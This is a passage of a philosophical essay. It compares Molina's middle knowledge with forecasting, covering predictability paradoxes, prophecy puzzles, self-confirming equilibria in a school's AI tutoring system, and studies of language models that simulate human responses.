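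Cohen sides with Suárez on the second point and argues that Molina was inconsistent. Molinists say that Roy can order spaghetti even though God knew, before creating him, that he would order pizza. If that knowledge leaves Roy free, then knowledge of what God would create should leave God free too. God could have created a different world, and if God had, a different conditional about God would have been true.

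A Molinist might answer that knowing your own future choice is different from knowing someone else's. Cohen replies that learning a fact doesn't normally take away an ability. The exceptions are facts about consequences. For example, if you learn that a lift button will set off a nuclear bomb, you may become unable to bring yourself to press it. Knowing which world you will create is not knowledge of that sort. Cohen also thinks supercomprehension doesn't help, because it concerns how God knows a conditional and not what makes the conditional true.

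If Cohen is right, God would know which world God was going to create before deciding anything. This is awkward for Molinists because Cohen argues that no one can rationally deliberate about whether to do something they are certain they will do. The philosopher Dana Nelkin offers a counterexample: a friend in need phones while you are enjoying dinner, and you may be certain that you will help before you have decided to. Cohen replies that you are deliberating about how to help, for instance whether to have dessert first, and not about whether to help. If all you could do was press a button at a fixed moment to save your friend's life, and you were certain you would press it, you would have nothing to deliberate about.

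Some philosophers think that God doesn't need to deliberate, because God would see at once which world was best. Cohen answers that there may be no best feasible world, so God might still have to weigh one against another. He accepts that philosophers disagree about how serious a problem it would be if God couldn't deliberate.

The comparison with Roy weakens Molina's argument, since Molina cannot claim that prior knowledge threatens God's freedom but no one else's. But his exclusion of God's own choices makes sense as a rule for planning. To choose between two worlds, God has to know what people would do in each, and a forecast of God's own choice would add nothing to the comparison. Similarly, a school deciding whether to tutor a pupil needs to know the pupil's risk with and without tutoring, not a forecast of its own decision. This shows only that a planner does not need such a forecast,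 and leaves open whether there are prevolitional truths about the planner's choices.

### Middle knowledge and a learned response model

As AI systems predict human behaviour more accurately, Madero (2025), in *The algorithm and the almighty*, asks what still separates divine omniscience from an algorithm's forecasts. Accuracy is only one difference between middle knowledge and a learned response model:

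| | Middle knowledge | Learned response model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | God's understanding of each possible person | Records of what people have done |
| Dependence on the knower's past acts | None | Past acts affected the people and the records |
| Certainty | What each person would do | How likely each response is |
| Untried circumstances | All of them | Estimates based on similar cases |
| Can the knower alter the conditionals? | No | Often |

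Molina's God knows how pupils would do without a tutor. This knowledge doesn't come from observation, so God doesn't need a pilot study in which some pupils go without one.

The difference in certainty matters most for individuals. If tutored pupils have a 20% risk of dropping out, the school can expect to lose about 20 of every 100 it tutors, but it doesn't know which ones. God would know which pupils would drop out, and whether some other kind of help would have kept each of them in school. If people are free in Molina's sense, more data may never give the school this knowledge, because nothing about a pupil or the pupil's situation determines the choice in advance.

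Probabilities are often good enough for a single decision. Adams observes that David would have been prudent to leave Keilah if he had known only that Saul would probably attack. Probabilities are much less reliable for a long plan. If a plan needs ten people to act as forecast, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the plan has about a 35% chance of working. A God with middle knowledge could rely on a plan with billions of such steps.

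A response model is also least reliable for rules that no one has tried, which is where a planner most needs it. In Molinism, God knows what people would do under such rules, and even what people who never exist would have done. A school has to guess how pupils would respond to a rule it has never tried, and Lucas's warning about economic policy applies to such guesses.

The school seems to have more power than Molina's God in one respect, because it can change how its pupils would respond. God cannot make it true that Eve would refuse the serpent, and can only send the toad instead. But the school might lower a pupil's risk without a tutor from 80% to 60% by spending a year teaching the pupil to study alone.

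This contrast depends partly on how much the conditionals include. Complete circumstances include everything in a person's past that affects the choice, so a pupil is in different circumstances before and after the year of teaching, and each set of circumstances has its own conditional. The school has moved the pupil from one set to the other, much as God replaces the serpent with the toad. It can alter the conditionals in its own model only because they leave out so much of the circumstances. Some philosophers allow God more influence. In Maverick Molinism, some of the conditionals would or might have been different if God had acted differently, although God's will doesn't make them true.

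### Forecast-invariant but not prevolitional

A forecast-invariant outcome, one that is the same whatever the forecast, resembles a prevolitional truth, because the answer to "what would happen if I did this?" doesn't depend on the forecast in the first case or on God's will in the second. A school with forecast-invariant figures can use them to choose an action without the circularity that Adams found in Plantinga's account.

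But forecast-invariance rules out the influence of only one act, issuing the forecast. A prevolitional truth does not depend on any act of the knower's will, past or present. A school's figures can easily be forecast-invariant without being prevolitional.

Suppose a school has tutored so generously for years that its pupils no longer learn to study alone. The risk of dropping out without a tutor has risen from 60% to 80%, while the risk with one is still 20%. No forecast the school issues this week will change either figure, so both are forecast-invariant, even though the school's past tutoring helped produce the 80%. Using an accurate response model, the school will find that tutoring lowers the risk by 60 percentage points. It may take this as proof of how much its pupils need tutors, but 20 of those points only offset the dependence that tutoring created.

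The school's past forecasts can also distort its estimate of an outcome that doesn't depend on forecasts. Suppose that tutoring would cut the risk from 50% to 20% for pupils who attend regularly, and from 80% to 40% for truants, whatever anyone forecasts. An earlier model forecast that truants would gain nothing from a tutor, so the school tutored only regular attenders and has no records of tutored truants. An analyst who assumes that tutoring lowers everyone's risk by the same 30 points will estimate a 50% risk for tutored truants, and one who trusts the earlier model will estimate 80%. The true figure is 40%. If the school accepts the 80% estimate, it will keep refusing truants a tutor and never collect the data that would reveal the mistake.

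These two problems need different remedies. If the school gave tutors to some truants at random, it would discover the 40% figure. Random assignment wouldn't reveal that the other pupils' risk without a tutor used to be 60%, because every pupil in the trial would already have grown up with the school's tutoring. To find that out, the school would need records from before the tutoring began, or similar pupils at a school that had never offered it. An institution that has influenced everyone it can observe may have no such comparison.

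Molina's God avoids both problems, even when people react to what they hear. A forecast that someone hears is part of that person's complete circumstances, so there is one conditional for a pupil who hears "80%", another for a pupil who hears "50%" and another for a pupil who hears nothing. Each conditional is forecast-invariant because its circumstances already specify what forecast, if any, the pupil hears. A school could try to copy this by adding conditions to its model, but it would have to identify every way a forecast might reach a pupil and learn the response to each. God can also use middle knowledge without revealing it, whereas a prophecy changes the circumstances of the person who hears it.

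## Telling people what they are predicted to do

Some people who hear a forecast of their own behaviour will do the opposite just to prove the forecaster wrong. This is the hardest case for a forecaster that discloses its predictions, and even an infallible forecaster faces it.

### The person who does the opposite

Suppose that Ann has to turn left or right at a junction and has decided to do the opposite of whatever a forecaster tells her she will do. Announcing either "left" or "right" will then make the forecast false, even if the forecaster knows all about her plan.

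Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, called such people "contrapredictive" and defined them by what they value. If u is the value a person places on proving the forecaster wrong, that person will defy any forecast when

u > value of the best option − value of the worst option

Suppose cycling to school is worth 5 to a pupil, taking the bus is worth 3, and proving a forecaster wrong is worth 4. The pupil will defy either forecast, because 4 is more than the difference of 2. But if graduating is worth 100 more than dropping out, the pupil won't drop out just to defy a forecast of graduation. We should expect people to defy forecasts mainly about small choices, unless they enjoy defiance more when the stakes are higher.

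Announcing a probability might seem to help. Scriven thought it would not, because someone who hears that they will choose an option r% of the time can choose it (100 − r)% of the time instead. Ann's response function is then

R(p) = 1 − p

where p is the forecast chance that she turns left. If the forecaster announces 70%, she might spin a pointer that sends her left 30% of the time. But Scriven's reply overlooks one forecast. A correct forecast has to satisfy p = 1 − p, so p must be 0.5. If the forecaster announces 50%, Ann turns left half the time, and the forecast is correct.

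The 50% forecast also gives her no new information, since she could have guessed it just from knowing that there are two directions, and it wouldn't help a friend decide where to wait for her. The forecaster can't do any better, though. The expected squared error of a forecast p is 3p² − 3p + 1, which is lowest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and rises to 1 at 0% or 100%. A forecaster that kept replacing its forecast with the last outcome would usually fail to reach 50%. If it started at 70%, it would alternate between 30% and 70% forever.

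Ann can make the 50% forecast wrong too if she stops using the pointer. If she turns left whenever the forecast chance of her turning left is 50% or less, and right whenever it is higher, her actual chance of turning left drops from 100% to 0% as the forecast rises past 50%, so no forecast is correct.

### Predictions that stay secret

The British neuroscientist Donald MacKay raised a related puzzle in 1960. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that a person's brain works deterministically and that an observer can predict the person's decision from the state of that brain. Believing the prediction would change the person's brain, so the prediction might no longer be correct.

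MacKay concluded from this that no statement about a future human choice is true in advance, which he thought left room for free choice even in a deterministic world. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) explains that he counted a prediction as true only if it would come true whether or not the person heard it, and whether or not the person believed it.

Rummens and Cuypers find the standard implausible because it requires a choice to be independent of some of its own causes. The standard would also exclude forecasts that are plainly correct. In the first school example, a forecast of 50% led staff to give the pupil enough help to bring the risk to exactly 50%. This forecast would not count as true under MacKay's standard, because the risk would have been 80% if nobody had heard it.

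Scriven made a different claim, that a defiant person can defeat a prediction even if nobody announces it. An insurer that refuses to cover a driver's car reveals what it expects, which may lead the driver to take more care. Someone who only suspects that a prediction has been made can work it out and do the opposite, if they know what information the forecaster has and can repeat its calculation in time. Scriven concluded that no amount of information would let a forecaster predict such a person correctly.

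In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found a hidden assumption in this argument, that the forecaster and the avoider can both finish their calculations. Each has to cover the other's reasoning, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does, and there may be no amounts that are enough for both. The prediction succeeds if only the forecaster finishes, but a forecaster that doesn't finish has to guess.

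For any forecaster, there could be an avoider with enough computing power to escape its predictions. It doesn't follow that some avoider could escape every forecaster's predictions, just as every number has a larger one but there is no largest number. Scriven could suppose that the avoider has unlimited computing power, but then the forecaster might too, and both could go on calculating forever.

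This reply defends only secret predictions, since Lewis and Richardson accept that an avoider who hears the prediction will make it false. An announcement gives Ann the result of the forecaster's calculation, so she can defy it without having the computing power to do the calculation herself.

### Knowing the answer without being able to announce it

Rummens and Cuypers remove the race between calculations by setting a deadline. A forecaster has to write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper, and a person then reads the slip and always chooses the other number. Suppose the forecaster writes 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. Everyone, including the forecaster, can then work out that the person will choose 1. But the forecaster can't correctly predict this on the slip, because if it wrote 1 instead, the person would choose 0.

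The forecaster therefore has no true prediction to announce, even though it knows what will happen. An observer outside the universe could predict both what the forecaster writes and what the person chooses, because nobody inside could read the observer's prediction. In a deterministic world the past already fixes both, but that doesn't guarantee that they match.

Rummens and Cuypers also describe the opposite case, a fatalist who always does what the slip says. Either number would then be correct, so the requirement to be correct doesn't determine which one the forecaster should write.

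Other philosophers ask why a perfect forecaster cannot correctly tell a defiant person what they will do. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, imagines a being with unlimited computing power that knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at some past moment. The being predicts which of two lamps a device will light, and the prediction is fed into the device, which lights the red lamp if the prediction is "green" and the green lamp if it is "red". If the being and the device both work as described, the prediction must be both right and wrong.

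One explanation is that nobody inside the world could measure its state precisely enough. Dorst finds this unsatisfying, because a simple device might be predictable from rough measurements. He prefers the view that the laws of nature are a summary of everything that ever happens. On that view, the laws depend partly on which lamp the device will light, so the forecaster can't know them beforehand. Dorst also notes that the contradiction disappears if the device never receives the prediction, which is true whichever explanation is right.

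Philosophers also disagree about what the puzzle shows about free will. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, points out that most people think they could make a policy of defying any prediction they heard, and argues that this kind of freedom is compatible with deterministic laws. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, denies that the puzzle supports free will in a deterministic world. Rummens and Cuypers note that anyone could program a computer to do the opposite of what it reads, so defying a prediction may not show freedom. Defiance isn't necessary for freedom either. Someone who hears that they will help a neighbour mend a shed, and sees no reason not to, can freely help. Molinists need this second point because they believe people can freely do what God has said they will do.

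### Peter's denial

According to the Gospels, Jesus told his disciple Peter on the night before the crucifixion that Peter would deny him three times before the cock crowed, and Peter did. If Jesus was God and could not be mistaken, it is hard to see how the denials were free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prophecy* explains that a spoken prophecy makes the usual problem of foreknowledge harder, because the words are already part of the past when Peter chooses.

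William Hasker, who denies that God knows future free choices, thinks Jesus based his prophecy of Peter's denials on Peter's character and tendencies, which would make it an exceptionally good forecast. The American Molinist Thomas Flint objects that if people are free, such detailed predictions based on their tendencies can't be reliable enough for God to assert.

Knowing the future would not be enough for God to make the prophecy either. *Prophecy Without Middle Knowledge* (Pruss, 2007) describes the circle that would result. Peter's denial explains why God foresees it, God's foresight explains why Jesus makes the prophecy, and hearing the prophecy helps explain why Peter denies him. Middle knowledge seems to break the circle, because God would know, before deciding whether to make the prophecy, what Peter would do if he heard it.

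But this answer runs into a problem that Flint himself noticed. The circumstances in a counterfactual of freedom are supposed to be complete, so they include the prophecy, and God cannot prophesy falsely. All of these statements are therefore true:

- If God told Peter that he would deny Jesus, Peter would deny Jesus.
- If God told Peter that he would stay loyal, Peter would stay loyal.
- If God told the disciple Andrew that he would deny Jesus, Andrew would deny Jesus.

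Anyone who accepts that God is infallible can know that these statements are true without knowing anything about Peter or Andrew. God also can't use them to choose what to say, because they support every possible prophecy equally. Pruss compares this to St Paul deciding whether to forbid divorce while writing under divine inspiration. Paul knows that whatever he writes will be true, but he still has to think about divorce to decide what to write.

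Because God is infallible, the response function satisfies R(p) = p for every divine prophecy, as it does for the fatalist who obeys the slip. The fatalist would obey even a false announcement, whereas the equation holds for Peter because nothing false counts as a divine prophecy. The equation therefore doesn't describe how Peter would react to hearing the words, which God needs to know to choose what to say.

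### Flint's answer and Pruss's repair

Flint first considered starting from what Peter would do if God said nothing. If Peter would deny Jesus in that case, and would necessarily deny him if God prophesied it, then he would deny Jesus either way. Pruss replies that hearing the prophecy might change Peter. Perhaps without it he would deny Jesus only because he didn't realise how weak he was, and the prophecy would warn him.

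Flint's fuller answer keeps Peter's belief the same and varies its cause. Peter might wrongly believe that God had prophesied his denial because a demon deceived him or because something went wrong in his brain. A false belief doesn't guarantee that Peter will deny Jesus, so God needs middle knowledge to know what he would do in each case. If Peter would deny Jesus in all of them, God can conclude that he would do so whatever caused the belief, including a real prophecy, and can then make the prophecy. If Peter would deny Jesus in only some of them, God can stay silent.

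Pruss objects that this still leaves out the only case that matters. Suppose Jesus wants to smile at Peter if and only if Peter will deny him. Jesus knows what Peter would do after imagining a smile, whatever made him imagine it. But a real smile could affect Peter differently, so Jesus would also need to know what Peter would do after a real one. With a prophecy, God's infallibility seems to supply the missing knowledge, but it adds no information about how Peter would choose.

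To close the gap, Pruss proposes a principle of relevant similarity. If two sets of circumstances differ only in ways that don't affect a person's conscious or unconscious state of mind, then whatever the person would freely do in one, they would freely do in the other. We seem to rely on this principle in ordinary life. If Bob drinks a cup of coffee at an enemy's house, we assume he would have drunk it even if it had contained a poison he couldn't taste. God could use the principle to infer how Peter would respond to a real prophecy from how he would respond to an identical hallucination.

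Pruss thinks the principle must be a necessary truth if it is true at all, because nobody can rerun a choice to check it. Believers in libertarian freedom may resist the principle because, if nothing settles Bob's choice beforehand, it isn't obvious why a difference he can't see must leave that choice the same. Pruss answers that people act for reasons, and Bob would have had the same reasons for drinking the poisoned coffee. That makes the principle plausible, but those reasons were also compatible with not drinking the coffee.

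Pruss then argues that God could use this principle to make prophecies without middle knowledge. God first decides that Peter will experience hearing the prophecy, whether he really hears it or hallucinates it. God then foresees that Peter will deny Jesus, and finally makes the prophecy real. Pruss admits that few cases would fit this description, but suggests a broader principle for Peter, who seems to have forgotten the prophecy by the time he denied Jesus. If the prophecy had also left his character unchanged, perhaps he would have acted the same without it.

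Corabi and Germino (2013) argue in *Prophecy, Foreknowledge, and Middle Knowledge* that God could not take these steps in that order. Before God can foresee what Peter does after the experience, the experience must have a particular cause. If that cause is a prophecy, God gave it without knowing what Peter would do, and if it is a hallucination, God can't turn it into a prophecy afterwards.

Corabi and Germino's second objection is that, to use the similarity principle, God has to know which of two possible choices Peter would have made in circumstances that never arose, even though everything leading up to the choice is the same in both cases. They see no good reason to allow God this knowledge while denying God middle knowledge. They therefore recommend a revised Molinism that combines middle knowledge with a necessary similarity principle.

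Under this revision, the same person must act alike in circumstances that seem identical, which raises the question of whether two exactly similar people must also act alike. Corabi and Germino admit that Molinists may have to say yes, and may be uncomfortable doing so. If one man freely took a bribe, an exact double in his place would take it too, which comes close to letting character and circumstances settle the choice.

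### The same belief from a different source

Flint's condition resembles forecast-invariance, in which an outcome stays the same whatever forecast is issued. But Flint asks only whether Peter would act the same if he held the same belief for a different reason, not whether he would act the same after a different prophecy or none.

Ann shows that this condition is much easier to satisfy. If she believes that the forecaster announced "left", she turns right, whether the forecaster said it, a friend tricked her or she misheard. Her behaviour depends only on the forecast she thinks she heard, so she meets the condition. But for a prophecy to be true, the person must also do what it says, and Ann does the opposite.

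A school could use Flint's idea by also conditioning its forecast on what the pupil believes about that forecast. Each figure would then be forecast-invariant, as long as the forecast affects the pupil only through this belief.

Rosenthal and Jacobson made a similar assumption when they told teachers that a test had picked out certain pupils, whom they had in fact chosen at random. Their experiment can show what a real forecast would do only if teachers respond to what they believe about the test, not to whether the forecast is genuine.

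Unlike God, a school can check this assumption, because its real forecasts can be wrong. It can compare pupils who receive real forecasts with similar pupils who receive the same figures at random. No such test is possible with an infallible prophet, whose real prophecies always come true whether or not the prophet knew how the listener would react.

### Whether God could prophesy people into being good

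Oppy and Saward, in *Molinism and divine prophecy of free actions*, turn the triviality of these conditionals into an argument against Molinism:

1. God can prophesy that someone will freely do something.
2. Necessarily, whatever God prophesies happens.
3. God knows this without middle knowledge, so God can choose any prophecy and rely on its coming true.
4. People can still act freely when God has prophesied all their actions.

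God could therefore fill the world with prophecies that everyone will freely do good, and they would come true. All else being equal, that world would be better than ours, so Molinists have to explain why God didn't create it.

Christians who accept that Jesus prophesied a free and blameworthy denial can't easily reject the first premise. To defend the fourth, Oppy and Saward imagine that God tells an angel the whole of history, destroys the angel and then creates the world exactly as planned. If people would have been free without the angel, it is hard to see how a conversation they knew nothing about could make them unfree.

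The angel case also reveals a weakness in the third premise. Suppose that Peter would deny Jesus if God told the angel nothing. Telling the angel that Peter will stay loyal changes nothing that Peter experiences, so it gives Peter no reason to be loyal. By Pruss's similarity principle, he would still deny Jesus, so God can't truthfully tell the angel that he will stay loyal. The second premise specifies what must be true if God makes a prophecy, but it doesn't imply that God can make whatever prophecy he chooses. Similarly, if someone truthfully reports rain, then it is raining, but it doesn't follow that people can make it rain by reporting it.

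In the bank-run example, by contrast, a newspaper that can correctly forecast either a 10% or a 90% chance of a run can choose which forecast comes true, because depositors read the forecast and react. A prophecy could influence Peter in the same way, but only as far as he would respond to hearing it.

Oppy and Saward reply that if the complete circumstances include the prophecy that Peter will stay loyal, then it can't be true that he would deny Jesus in those circumstances. Any conditional on which he would deny Jesus must be about different circumstances, in which God makes no such prophecy.

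Molinists can answer that the circumstances include what Peter hears but not the fact that the speaker is infallible. Pruss, like Corabi and Germino, already excludes from the circumstances anything that would logically guarantee the choice. But this means giving up the simpler rule that the circumstances include everything before the choice that could influence it. The argument therefore requires Molinists to explain what they leave out of the circumstances and why, but it doesn't show that God could use prophecy to control people.

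### The stubborn heretic

Peter heard a plain prediction, "you will deny me". In *Revealing the counterfactuals*, Moravec (2021) asks instead what would happen if God revealed a counterfactual of freedom to the person it described. The example is a stubborn heretic who does the opposite of whatever she learns God has planned for her.

Suppose that she would go to the park if God said nothing. God tells her, "If you were in these circumstances, you would go to the park." She decides to defy God and stays at home. The conditional is still true, but it was about circumstances in which God said nothing, and she is no longer in them. God could then reveal a second conditional, which describes what she does after hearing the first, but this changes her circumstances again:

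| What God has revealed | What she does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Goes to the park |
| Conditional 1 | Stays at home |
| Conditionals 1 and 2 | Goes to the park |
| Conditionals 1, 2 and 3 | Stays at home |

Each conditional correctly describes one row of the table, and when God reveals it, she moves to the next row. This is Morgenstern's regress again, except that God never says anything false. Like Ann's forecaster, God never reaches a statement that matches what she does after hearing it.

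Moravec argues that God can't escape this problem. If the revelations never end, the person receiving them never acts. If they stop, she acts on the false belief that the last conditional applies to her and that she is defying it. God would then have deceived her with a true statement, as a mother does when she tells a stubborn child, "If I left you alone, you would eat the cake", hoping that the child won't eat it. Most people would forgive the mother, but Moravec doesn't think that God should deceive anyone.

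A cleverer heretic would notice that the first conditional no longer applies. Moravec thinks she would then ask why God had revealed it, conclude that God expected the revelation to change her mind, and try to defy that expectation instead. She would either keep reasoning forever or stop with a false belief about what God expects. Her reasoning resembles the race between forecaster and avoider that Lewis and Richardson described, except that Molina's God would know where she would stop. Moravec doubts that anything in the heretic's character or circumstances could make it true that she would stop at one point rather than another.

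Moravec thinks that Molinists have overlooked the problem because Peter's case was unusual. Peter heard a plain prediction instead of a conditional, had forgotten it when he acted, and wasn't determined to defy it. Oedipus, in the Greek legend, did remember the prophecy that he would kill his father, and he fulfilled it by trying to avoid it. But he thought he could outwit the oracle, whereas the heretic knows that God can't be wrong.

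Molinists can reply that the first conditional is incomplete because it doesn't mention the revelation. A complete version would read, "If you were in these circumstances and heard this, you would go to the park." That is false, so God would never say it. Moravec answers that the original conditional is complete as a description of circumstances without a revelation, and that God could still reveal it. This seems right, but it suggests a way to avoid the problem. God could tell her, "If I had said nothing, you would have gone to the park. That no longer tells you what you will do." She would then have no reason to form the false belief, and no prediction to defy.

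The clever heretic can't infer what God expects her to do just from the fact that God has spoken. She might still suspect that God wanted to change her mind, but God could have other reasons for telling her. Moravec gives the example of an adult who encourages a child to help a friend by saying that the child was always sure to help anyone in need, if asked.

Molinists can also say that God would never create such a person or never reveal such things to her. Moravec objects that they need a reason for this restriction apart from their wish to save middle knowledge, and finds it strange that a person's stubbornness could limit what God can reveal. But truthfulness already provides a reason, because no truthful speaker can tell Ann which way she will turn if she will do the opposite of whatever she hears. Giving up middle knowledge, as Moravec recommends, would not remove this limit.

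Moravec's argument shows that Molinists need a great many conditionals, including some about what people would do if they learned other conditionals. Anyone who doubts that anything could make even one counterfactual of freedom true will find so many even harder to accept.

### What a forecaster can disclose, and to whom

Scriven thought that God could know what people will do only by hiding this knowledge from them or removing their ability to defy it. But people who can defy a forecast may not want to. A school can tell most pupils their risk if it accounts for how they will react.

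Suppose that a pupil who hears no forecast has a 40% risk of dropping out, and that hearing one prompts some extra work, which lowers the risk by a quarter of the forecast figure:

R(p) = 0.4 − 0.25p

The school can truthfully tell this pupil that the risk is 32%. The pupil reacts against the forecast, as Ann does, but much less strongly, so the correct figure still contains some information. By contrast, the only figure anyone can truthfully give Ann is 50%, and only if she uses the pointer.

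The school could also say, "If we had told you nothing, your risk would have been 40%." If that was true before the pupil heard it, it stays true whatever the pupil does next. The statement may still encourage or discourage the pupil, and a pupil who takes it as a forecast will be misled, much like the heretic. The school should therefore explain that 40% is what the pupil's risk would have been without the conversation.

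A forecaster can tell somebody else which way Ann will turn if the listener doesn't pass the prediction on or act on it in a way that affects her. Oppy and Saward's angel meets this condition, as does a researcher who keeps the prediction in a sealed envelope until Ann has turned. A school counsellor usually doesn't, because schools give counsellors forecasts so that they will act on them. The forecast given to the counsellor therefore has to account for the help that will follow, and the pupil may guess the forecast from that help, like the driver the insurer turned away.

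Telling some people their forecasts can also make it harder to know what to tell others. Molina's God knows what each person would do after hearing no forecast, even if everyone has heard one. But a school can estimate the 40% only from similar pupils who heard no forecast, and if it tells every pupil their risk, it will eventually have no recent records of pupils who weren't told.

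## Steering people with a model of their responses

A school's past choices decide which records it has, and pupils who heard no forecast are only one group that can go missing. Suppose the school now hands its choices to an AI system, which predicts how each pupil would respond to each kind of help and picks the one with the best expected result. In year t it chooses

a_t = the action a with the highest E[U(Y) | x, a] under M_t

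where x is what the system knows about the pupil, Y is what happens to the pupil and U(Y) is how good that is. M_t is the response model, fitted to records of earlier pupils, what the system did to them and how they turned out.

Even if U measures what is really good for pupils and M_t fits the records as well as any model could, the system can still go wrong, because its earlier actions determined what the records contain. Unlike Molina's God, who knows the conditionals before making any decision, the system has to make many decisions before it has a model worth using.

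### Beliefs that nothing tests

Suppose the system can give each pupil at risk either a tutor or a mentor, an adult who meets the pupil every week but doesn't teach. The system has used tutors for years, and M_t correctly forecasts that 30% of tutored pupils drop out. It has never used mentors, so M_t extrapolates from other kinds of help and forecasts that 42% of mentored pupils would drop out. The true figure is 10%. The system therefore gives every pupil at risk a tutor, 30% drop out as forecast, and next year's records contain no sign of the mistake about mentors.

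Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine defined it in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) as a situation in which each person does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about how others would respond to actions nobody takes.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call a false belief of this kind a "superstition". They point out that its fate depends on the direction of the error:

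| Error about mentors | Forecast dropout | True dropout | System's choice | What the records then show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too pessimistic | 42% | 10% | Tutors for everyone | Nothing about mentors |
| Too optimistic | 10% | 42% | Mentors for everyone | The mistake, once pupils start to leave |

Mistaken enthusiasm can do a lot of damage before anyone notices it, but it produces the evidence against itself. Mistaken pessimism can last forever.

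A policymaker's own policy may also produce the behaviour that supports a superstition. In an example that Fudenberg and Levine simplify from a model by Alesina and Angeletos, a government redistributes income heavily. People therefore have little reason to invest, so most differences in income come from luck and redistribution looks fair. The government believes that people wouldn't invest even if it redistributed less. It expects less redistribution to lower its score from 1.5 to 1, but people would in fact start investing and the score would rise to 2.

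Laboratory games suggest that people lose money by not knowing how others would respond. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Refusing a low offer costs the second player money, which economists often cite as evidence of spite or a sense of fairness. Fudenberg and Levine report that first players lost three to five times as much by not knowing which other offers would have succeeded as second players lost by refusing.

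A very capable system might avoid some superstitions by reasoning. If the government knew what investors wanted, it could work out that they would invest more under a lower tax. The school's system might also infer from what pupils say about loneliness that a mentor would help them. But that conclusion would depend on a theory of what pupils want, and the system couldn't confirm from its records that the theory holds for mentors.

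### The price of finding out

The direct remedy is to try mentors on some pupils. Suppose the system's forecast of 42% averages an 80% chance that half of mentored pupils would drop out and a 20% chance that only 10% would. If it gives mentors to 50 pupils, its forecast is that 21 of them will drop out, six more than the 15 who would if they had tutors.

The trial may still be worth running. If the school has 200 pupils at risk each year and mentors turn out to be the better choice, switching would prevent 40 dropouts a year. A 20% chance of that means eight fewer dropouts a year on average, so the expected benefit exceeds the harm within the first year. But the pupils in the trial bear the risk and most of the benefit goes to later pupils, so a system designed to reduce dropouts only among current pupils would never run the trial.

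A system that gave equal weight to all future pupils would have the opposite problem. Suppose it estimated only a 1% chance that mentors were better. In expectation, the trial would then cause about ten dropouts and prevent 0.4 a year, so it would take about 25 years to prevent as many as it caused. A system planning over a century would still run the trial, then test other unlikely ideas. Fudenberg and Levine find that patient players experiment more. In a school, this means that a more patient system would give more pupils help that it predicts will be worse.

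Even patient players can keep superstitions about what would happen two or more steps away from normal practice. The school might learn how pupils do with mentors, but not how mentored pupils would do if they later chose their own courses, because too few would reach that point.

Small trials can also mislead. Fudenberg and Levine imagine two countries that attract a foreign investor by granting monopolies. If only one country stops, it loses all its investment to the other, so an analyst would conclude that monopolies are essential. But if both countries stopped, the investor would stay in both, and welfare per country would be 4 instead of the 3.3 that the analyst estimates for monopolies. Two neighbouring schools that pay tutors a bonus could make the same mistake. If only one dropped the bonus, it would lose its tutors to the other, even if both could safely drop it together.

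Asking for volunteers makes a trial fairer, but volunteers may respond differently from other pupils. The school could learn a lot about pupils who like trying new things and very little about the rest.

### Letting simulated people take the risk

Giving a simulated pupil a bad mentor harms no one. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, a paper on language models that imitate particular people, mentions this advantage, though its subtitle refers to "five systematic distortions" in the imitations. For the school, the important test of any such model is whether it can predict how pupils would respond to kinds of help that nobody has tried.

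Centaur is a model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choices these participants made, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for each task.

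Centaur also predicted people's responses better than the original Llama did on tasks outside its training. These included a familiar game with magic carpets in place of spaceships, a gambling game with three options instead of two, and a set of logic questions. Centaur can therefore predict how new people will respond and, to some extent, how people will respond to new tasks. But these were laboratory tasks, and none was meant to change the course of anyone's life.

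Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives the example of a two-stage game in which some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces this mixture of strategies without any explicit mechanism for planning. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, see its fundamental limitation as a failure to understand instructions. These criticisms matter to a school only when it tries a new kind of help, because a model that has learned patterns of behaviour without the reasons for them has little basis for predicting how people will respond.

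For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and asked it to answer a social survey as each person would. It matched people's answers 85% as accurately as they matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulation would match about 68%. This measures how well the model predicts what people think now, but a school would also need to know how a mentor would change them.

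Predicting the results of experiments comes closer to this. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4, by now an old model, to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. For comparisons on which the experimenters had stated a hypothesis, its predictions correlated at 0.81 with the observed effects. The predictions remained accurate for studies published after its training data ended, so at least some of the interventions were new to it. In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 was good at ranking interventions but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. He also warns of misuse, since the model could identify the existing messages that would most discourage people from getting Covid vaccines.

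A good ranking is enough to choose between a tutor and a mentor if both cost the same, but deciding whether either is worth paying for requires an estimate of how large its effect will be. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, compared GPT-4's predictions with a forecast that no intervention would have any effect. GPT-4's squared error was only 10% lower. When they scaled all its predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies, the reduction rose to 66%. The predictions contained useful information, but estimating the scaling factor required results from real people.

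They also found that many apparent successes were easy to achieve. GPT-4 came acceptably close to the human result in 58 of 156 comparisons, but in 42 of those, a forecast of no effect would have passed the same test. In the other 16, that forecast would have failed, and only one or two such cases would be expected by chance.

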